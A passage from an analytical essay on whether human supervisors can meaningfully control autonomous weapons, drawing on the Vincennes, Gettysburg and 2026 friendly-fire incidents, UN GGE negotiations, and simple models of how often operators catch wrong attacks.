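In their reviews, Crist suggested a programme to study how stress affects crews on complex warships, and Crowe asked for displays that separate crucial information from the rest. The Navy then set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS.

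Jeffrey Morrison, Richard Kelly and colleagues built a prototype display that showed how each track had behaved over time, so users could see when an aircraft was climbing. It also set out the evidence for and against different explanations of what the track was. Experienced naval officers who used it in simulated engagements needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, recognised more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

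That is good evidence for showing history and conflicting evidence on the screen, but weaker evidence that the display would prevent another shootdown like the one by the Vincennes, because more defensive actions are an improvement only when the threats are real. To settle that, researchers would need to count attacks on harmless aircraft separately.

Other TADMUS researchers worked on training. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught naval teams to recognise rising stress and change how they coordinated, such as by passing on information before being asked. The trained teams performed better than a control group. But the petty officer on the Vincennes was already volunteering wrong information at every opportunity, so crews also need a habit of checking. Marvin Cohen and colleagues trained officers to look for evidence against their own assessment and to imagine how it could be mistaken,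 and those officers noticed more conflicting evidence. Crowe had proposed a simpler rule, that a senior air-warfare officer should confirm any report that changes the tactical picture just as the captain is about to fire.

### The Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired at two US F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one. The crew had mistaken the jet for one of the anti-ship cruise missiles that Houthi forces in Yemen were launching at the carrier group. Air Force Times (2025) reports that the Houthis had reacted faster than expected to American air strikes that evening, and that the cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

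The Vincennes crew misreported what working sensors showed, whereas the Gettysburg crew assumed that important equipment was working when it was failing. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours earlier in the evening. The identification system had broken down repeatedly, and according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement.

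The investigators wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They were much harsher than the 1988 investigators, calling the decision to fire neither responsible nor prudent. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) notes that officials called the incident preventable despite the pressure of combat. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this lack of joint training among the causes, along with a "lack of forceful backup", meaning crew members did not challenge the mistake strongly enough.

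The attempt to stop the shooting also went badly. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." News of possible friendly fire spread, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship in about the first minute, so a faster order might not have saved the first jet. But the crew had also targeted a third jet, which they did not fire at. A weapon that attacks unless someone vetoes it would have gone ahead with the attack during those five minutes.

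The Navy has since spent over $55 million fixing Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. It found that the problem with the identification system affected other ships too, so a calmer crew would not have been enough to solve it.

### Friendly fire in 2026

On the night of 1 March 2026, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and says the cause was under investigation. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed press reports, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down. If so, a pilot made the mistake rather than a missile battery's crew.

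On 4 December a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. The military's preliminary assessment is that another American aircraft targeted the jet by mistake, after several Iranian drone and missile threats in the area (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). A full investigation is under way.

Like the Vincennes incident, each of these happened during or soon after real attacks. Air defenders do most of their firing when an enemy is attacking, so most of their mistakes would happen then even if stress had no effect. Attacks also produce many tracks at once and leave less time to check them. Only a detailed investigation can separate the effects of stress from these other factors, and so far the preliminary statements on the 2026 losses give little more than who was involved.

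People can evidently attack the wrong target even when they are far from any war and no missiles are coming at them. In late February 2026, the US military used a laser in Texas to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (Fortune, 2026). Senator Tammy Duckworth, who was concerned about coordination between agencies, then asked for a joint investigation into this shootdown and another recent use of such a laser in Texas (Reuters, 2026).

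### Does distance protect a remote supervisor?

A supervisor in another country has no reason to fear for their own life, which should remove one source of stress. But being far away does not lengthen the veto period, and the supervisor may still know that people near the weapon will die if a real missile gets through, and that other people will die if the weapon shoots down an airliner by mistake.

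In the Vincennes case, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the regional commander, was a kind of remote supervisor, aboard another ship away from the gunfight. When the Vincennes reported an approaching F-14, he agreed to the attack within about a minute. Fogarty found that Less's staff had no time to verify the report. Airline schedules were available in the operations office, but nobody had plotted them in the room where Less was working. Less also did not know that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

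Admiral Less was safer than Rogers but had less information, all of it from the people under fire. They mistakenly told him, without qualification, that the aircraft was an F-14. The Predator crew who followed the three vehicles in Uruzgan were in Nevada, out of danger, and had hours to decide, but they still played down reports of children.

Distance would help more if the remote supervisor received the sensor data directly and had a specific job, such as looking for signs that the target is civilian. Someone outside the fight could have watched Flight 655's altitude while Rogers dealt with the boats. The connection would have to be fast enough for the supervisor to check the data before the veto period ended.

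An armed force could test how much being away from the fighting helps a supervisor's judgement by giving two groups of trained officers the same radar tracks and the same few minutes to assess them. One group would work in a shaking, noisy simulator with gunboats attacking, and the other in a quiet office. The researchers would count how many officers in each group noticed that the airliner was climbing.

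## What do rules on human control assume about the supervisor's attention?

The main policies and proposals on autonomous weapons require someone to understand the weapon and be able to stop it, but they put almost no limit on how much other work that person may be given.

### What the texts ask of the operator

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the displays readily and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon is designed for supervision, its operator must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

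The directive also exempts some supervised weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. These weapons defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, when supervisors have the least time to veto and the most attacks to judge at once.

Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, sets the most demanding conditions. He ranks human control on five levels. At the best level, a person with full awareness of the target area deliberates about each attack. He might accept an operator who picks from the computer's list of targets, if the operator really weighs each one. He rejects approving a single suggestion, vetoing within a short time, and leaving everything to the machine. He bases this ranking on psychology, arguing that people thinking quickly and automatically build a story from whatever is in view and ignore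 what is missing. For example, a man firing a rifle may look hostile to someone who hasn't seen the wolf hunting his goats. But Sharkey gives no figure for "sufficient time", and an operator who meets his conditions for the first attack of a shift could fail to meet them by the fortieth.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), also asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would rule out buses, even those carrying soldiers. A bus used that way may be purely civilian again by the time a weapon strikes it, and under the rule the supervisor wouldn't have to notice the change. But the rule depends on the machine recognising a bus, and it doesn't affect how many other attacks the supervisor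 has to judge.

The December 2025 draft by the UN's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, came closest to limiting the supervisor's workload. It asked states to restrict the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously, and to reduce automation bias "as much as possible". But the restriction was per weapon, not per supervisor. Someone supervising 40 weapons that may each attack three times could face 120 attacks. If they all came within ten minutes, the supervisor would have five seconds for each.

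The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the Korean weekly 한겨레21, compares it with the June draft and reports that the final version dropped the restriction on the number of engagements and the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final version also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan had opposed that word order because it could allow a machine to exercise control. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns.

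Another late change to the text is small but matters for attention. The December draft asked states to ensure that operators and commanders understand what a weapon can and can't do. In the last week of talks, the chair told delegates that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the text would ask states only to ensure that these things can be understood, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The change is realistic about people, but a manual that an engineer can follow with time to study it arguably meets the new wording, even if the operator on duty hasn't understood it.

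The supervisor may also have to understand more than a single weapon. The final report defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, the sensor that finds a target and the part that confirms it may change with the circumstances. An operator who has learned the weaknesses of one radar might then be deciding whether to veto attacks based on another radar's data.

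The directive, Sharkey's conditions, the ICRC's working paper and the December draft set no limit on an operator's workload, the length of a watch, or the number of weapons or attacks per supervisor. Leaving out numbers is excusable, because the right ones depend on the weapon, the display and the crew, but a rule could still require each armed force to measure its own limits and keep to them. Russia told a later meeting that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

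### The argument from attention limits

The case against counting such supervision as control has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To control an attack, a person must be able to notice that it is wrong and prevent it.
2. A person doesn't have that ability if they have only seconds to veto each attack, several attacks to judge at once, and a machine that is nearly always right.
3. So a person who supervises weapons under those conditions does not control their attacks.

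The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but "able" needs a definition, because nobody catches every mistake. One measure is the share of wrong attacks that the supervisor stops. To stop one, the supervisor has to be watching, be free to judge the attack before the veto period ends, and recognise the mistake. If these three conditions are independent, the expected share is the product of their probabilities.

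Suppose an operator is watching 90% of the time and gets to 60% of the attacks in time. If one attack in 100 is wrong, an operator with a d′ of 2 who tries to minimise errors recognises about 10% of the wrong attacks. This operator therefore stops 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1, or about 5%, of them. The 90% and 60% are invented, and the real figures could be better or worse. The three figures are also unlikely to be independent, since a raid that creates a queue of attacks makes each one harder to judge.

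The ability to catch mistakes doesn't give operators much control if they aren't allowed to use it. An operator could catch most of the mistakes by stopping attacks on weaker evidence of error, but would then also stop many sound attacks, and a commander with missiles coming in would soon forbid that.

The argument applies only to supervision under the conditions in the second premise. Someone who watches one slow weapon and has an hour to decide may well control it.

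### Deciding before launch

Türkiye accepted the UN text on the understanding that it does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic UN transcript. On this view, a person can control an attack through decisions made before it starts, so the first premise is wrong.

There is a good case for exercising human control before an attack begins. An officer who orders artillery fire controls it by choosing the place, time and ammunition, even though nobody can call back the shell. That officer may have maps, legal advice and enough rest, none of which helps a supervisor with 15 seconds to veto an attack. If people judge badly at the last moment, it makes sense to have them judge earlier. Some legal scholars go further and divide control among everyone involved over the weapon's life, from the software designers to the commanders who decide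 where to use it. These scholars accept that operators lose vigilance and trust machines too much, but still give operators tasks such as authorising updates and ending missions.

Decisions made before launch remain sound only while the facts behind them remain true. Suppose there is a 1% chance each minute that a civilian vehicle enters an area that was empty when the commander approved the attack. The chance that at least one has entered is about 10% after ten minutes, 45% after an hour and 99% after eight hours. A commander can therefore control a weapon that searches a patch of open sea for ten minutes much as they would control an artillery barrage. If a weapon patrols a road all night, either it has to recognise civilians or somebody has to watch for them.

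The commander also has to know roughly what the weapon will do. The June draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. 한겨레21 reports that the final version dropped this prohibition. Israel's delegation had argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but doesn't make lawful use depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects. The United States considered the clause redundant because another one already required lawful use. Türkiye said absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it.

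The clause mattered a good deal for control, though Israel and the United States may be right about the law. When a commander can predict less before launch, control of the weapon depends more on someone noticing problems afterwards.

Early decisions can also cause the mistake. Before the Patriot crew saw the British Tornado, someone had set the computer's criteria too broadly. Only the crew could still catch the error, and they didn't. An armed force has a reasonable case for relying on careful planning with some weapons, but it shouldn't also promise that a supervisor will catch whatever the planners got wrong.

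### Better displays and better training

Other opponents agree that control means being able to stop wrong attacks, but they argue that supervisors could do this better with good displays and training. Many of the experiments with discouraging results used students and crude tools. The Vincennes had large screens that could not show an aircraft's altitude, and Patriot crews qualified in months while air traffic controllers took years. The US directive and the UN's December draft both call for understandable displays and trained operators, so their drafters evidently think these help.

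They do help, and the three probabilities show where. The table assumes that a better display raises d′ from 2 to 3.6, the level people reached when searching simulated luggage for weapons. In the third row, the operator has the old display, but software holds each attack until the operator has dealt with the previous one.

| | Watching | Free in time | Recognises the mistake | Wrong attacks stopped |
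|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement | 90% | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Better display | 90% | 60% | 70% | 38% |
| One attack at a time | 90% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| Both changes | 90% | 100% | 70% | 63% |

The better display makes by far the largest difference. But as long as the operator reaches only 60% of attacks in time, even a perfect display could not raise the total above 54%. Nobody has shown that a real display would raise d′ by this much. The conditions that cause a radar error usually leave the operator with poor evidence too.

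The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that people who work inside a digital targeting system come to perceive and judge through it, which weakens their capacity for moral judgement even while they are paying attention. If she is right, a cleaner display could weaken that judgement further, because an operator who sees a neat icon for an armoured vehicle has less reason to wonder whether it is really a tractor than one who sees a blurred shape.

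Researchers could test part of this by showing some operators the sensor image before the computer's label and others the label first, then counting how many wrong labels each group rejects. Her claim about moral judgement would be harder to test.

Training courses for Patriot crews had barely become longer by 2006, so the fact that crews still fell short that year doesn't prove that training can't work. But a state that relies on training should have to show that its crews catch planted mistakes when these appear at a realistic rate.

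### Limits on numbers and tempo

An armed force can also accept the argument and change the conditions supervisors work under. If they fail because they have too many attacks to judge in too little time, it can give them fewer weapons to supervise and longer to veto each attack.

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini would make strict human control the default and let states agree on exceptions for particular kinds of mission. Under their proposal, a veto might be enough for a purely defensive weapon that fires at objects such as incoming missiles. This is more practical than one standard for everything. However, Patriot crews in 2003 believed that they were firing at incoming missiles, and they killed three airmen. The exception covers some of the weapons that are hardest to supervise. The best argument for it is that a slower arrangement could let real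 missiles through. That is a reason to accept less control, but it doesn't show that the crew has enough.

Limits suit weapons that go looking for targets much better, because an attack on a parked vehicle can usually wait for the supervisor.

Slowing the tempo isn't enough by itself. In the table, an operator who judges one attack at a time but can't recognise a mistake still stops only 9% of the wrong attacks.

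Limits also have to hold during a war. The Joint Staff overruled some of the Air Force's refusals to fly more drone patrols, and a limit on weapons per supervisor would come under the same pressure, probably when it mattered most. The limit is more likely to last if software enforces it and nobody in the field can change it, but commanders will be reluctant to buy a weapon that they can't make fire faster when they are losing.

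### People make mistakes without automation too

A supervisor who stops only 5% of wrong attacks sounds useless, but people fighting without autonomous weapons have also done terribly. In Uruzgan they had hours to look, and on the Vincennes they had a computer with the aircraft's correct altitude. Russia told the United Nations meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce the kind of harm humanitarian law is meant to prevent.

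People who reply this way can reject the first premise, because by its standard many ordinary soldiers don't control their attacks either. Or they can accept the conclusion and answer that saving lives matters more than control. The second version is stronger. If, for example, 5% of attacks are wrong when people choose the targets and 1% are wrong when a machine does, using the machine means four fewer wrong attacks per 100, even if its supervisor is asleep.

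A lower error rate would be a serious reason to use the machine, but someone has to show that the rate is lower. The 11 American Patriot engagements in 2003 are far too few to show this, and a fair comparison needs the same kinds of targets and the same enemy. Even with a lower error rate, there can be more wrong attacks in total if the machine leads an armed force to attack far more often.

Machine errors also repeat in a way human errors often don't. A fault in a software update can affect every weapon that runs it until someone notices, whereas a tired gunner may misjudge one vehicle. It may be more realistic to expect a supervisor to spot a run of similar errors and stop the whole fleet than to judge every attack.

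The comparison of error rates is evidence in favor of the machine, but it doesn't show that the supervisor contributes anything. A government that defends a weapon by its low error rate can publish that rate without claiming that a human is in control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would not accept accuracy as a substitute for human control. They want a human to catch failures, to be accountable for the attack, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. A very accurate machine would make the first role less important, but the other two would still matter, and an operator with five seconds per attack can hardly perform them properly.

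### Who is to blame for a missed mistake?

The UN's December draft states that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and that states must ensure individual accountability through a chain of command. But it does not specify which person should be held accountable. The easiest person to identify is the operator who could have pressed the button. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

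It is unfair to blame people for failing to do what they could not have done. The practical test for a supervisor is whether other trained and rested operators would have caught the mistake with the same screen and the same number of seconds, after the same long run of correct attacks. If 90 out of 100 would have missed it, missing it is little evidence of carelessness.

Investigators could find out by running the episode in a simulator with crews who don't know which attack is wrong. This would also guard against hindsight, since an investigator who knows the answer can study a single track for a week. In the F/A-18 case, an Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director, a recommendation Hawley attributed to hindsight. A simulator trial might have settled whether the director deserved it.

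An operator who switched off an alarm or ignored an order to cease fire would still deserve blame for carelessness, however hard the mistake was to see. A drone pilot who hides a lack of sleep because colleagues would otherwise have to cover the shift is harder to judge. The pilot breaks a rule, but whoever understaffed the squadron gave the pilot a strong reason to break it.

Criminal courts will often find nobody guilty when an operator honestly fails to notice a mistake. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness, and such an operator has none of these. The state can still owe victims compensation for unlawful acts by its forces, even if no individual is found guilty.

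When an operator fails to stop a wrong attack, the blame should often go to people higher up. Suppose crews in tests stopped one wrong attack in twenty, and a commander then gives a single operator 40 weapons and 15 seconds to veto each attack. The operator's misses are a predictable result of that decision, and it should be easier to prove that the commander had seen the test results than that the operator's mind had wandered. If the commander asked for more staff and a higher headquarters refused, the headquarters shares the blame.

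All this depends on records. According to 한겨레21, a University of Nottingham representative at the UN talks defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. After the final text dropped the word "traceability", the head of a South Korean peace group who had watched the talks said it would be harder to trace what went wrong after an accident.

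Even the proposed definition covered only the machine. To judge a supervisor fairly, an investigator would also need to know how long the supervisor had been on watch, how many other attacks were waiting, and how long the wrong one was on the screen. If the log shows only that no veto came, a supervisor who had two seconds to respond looks as negligent as one who had a minute. A console could record all three details automatically.
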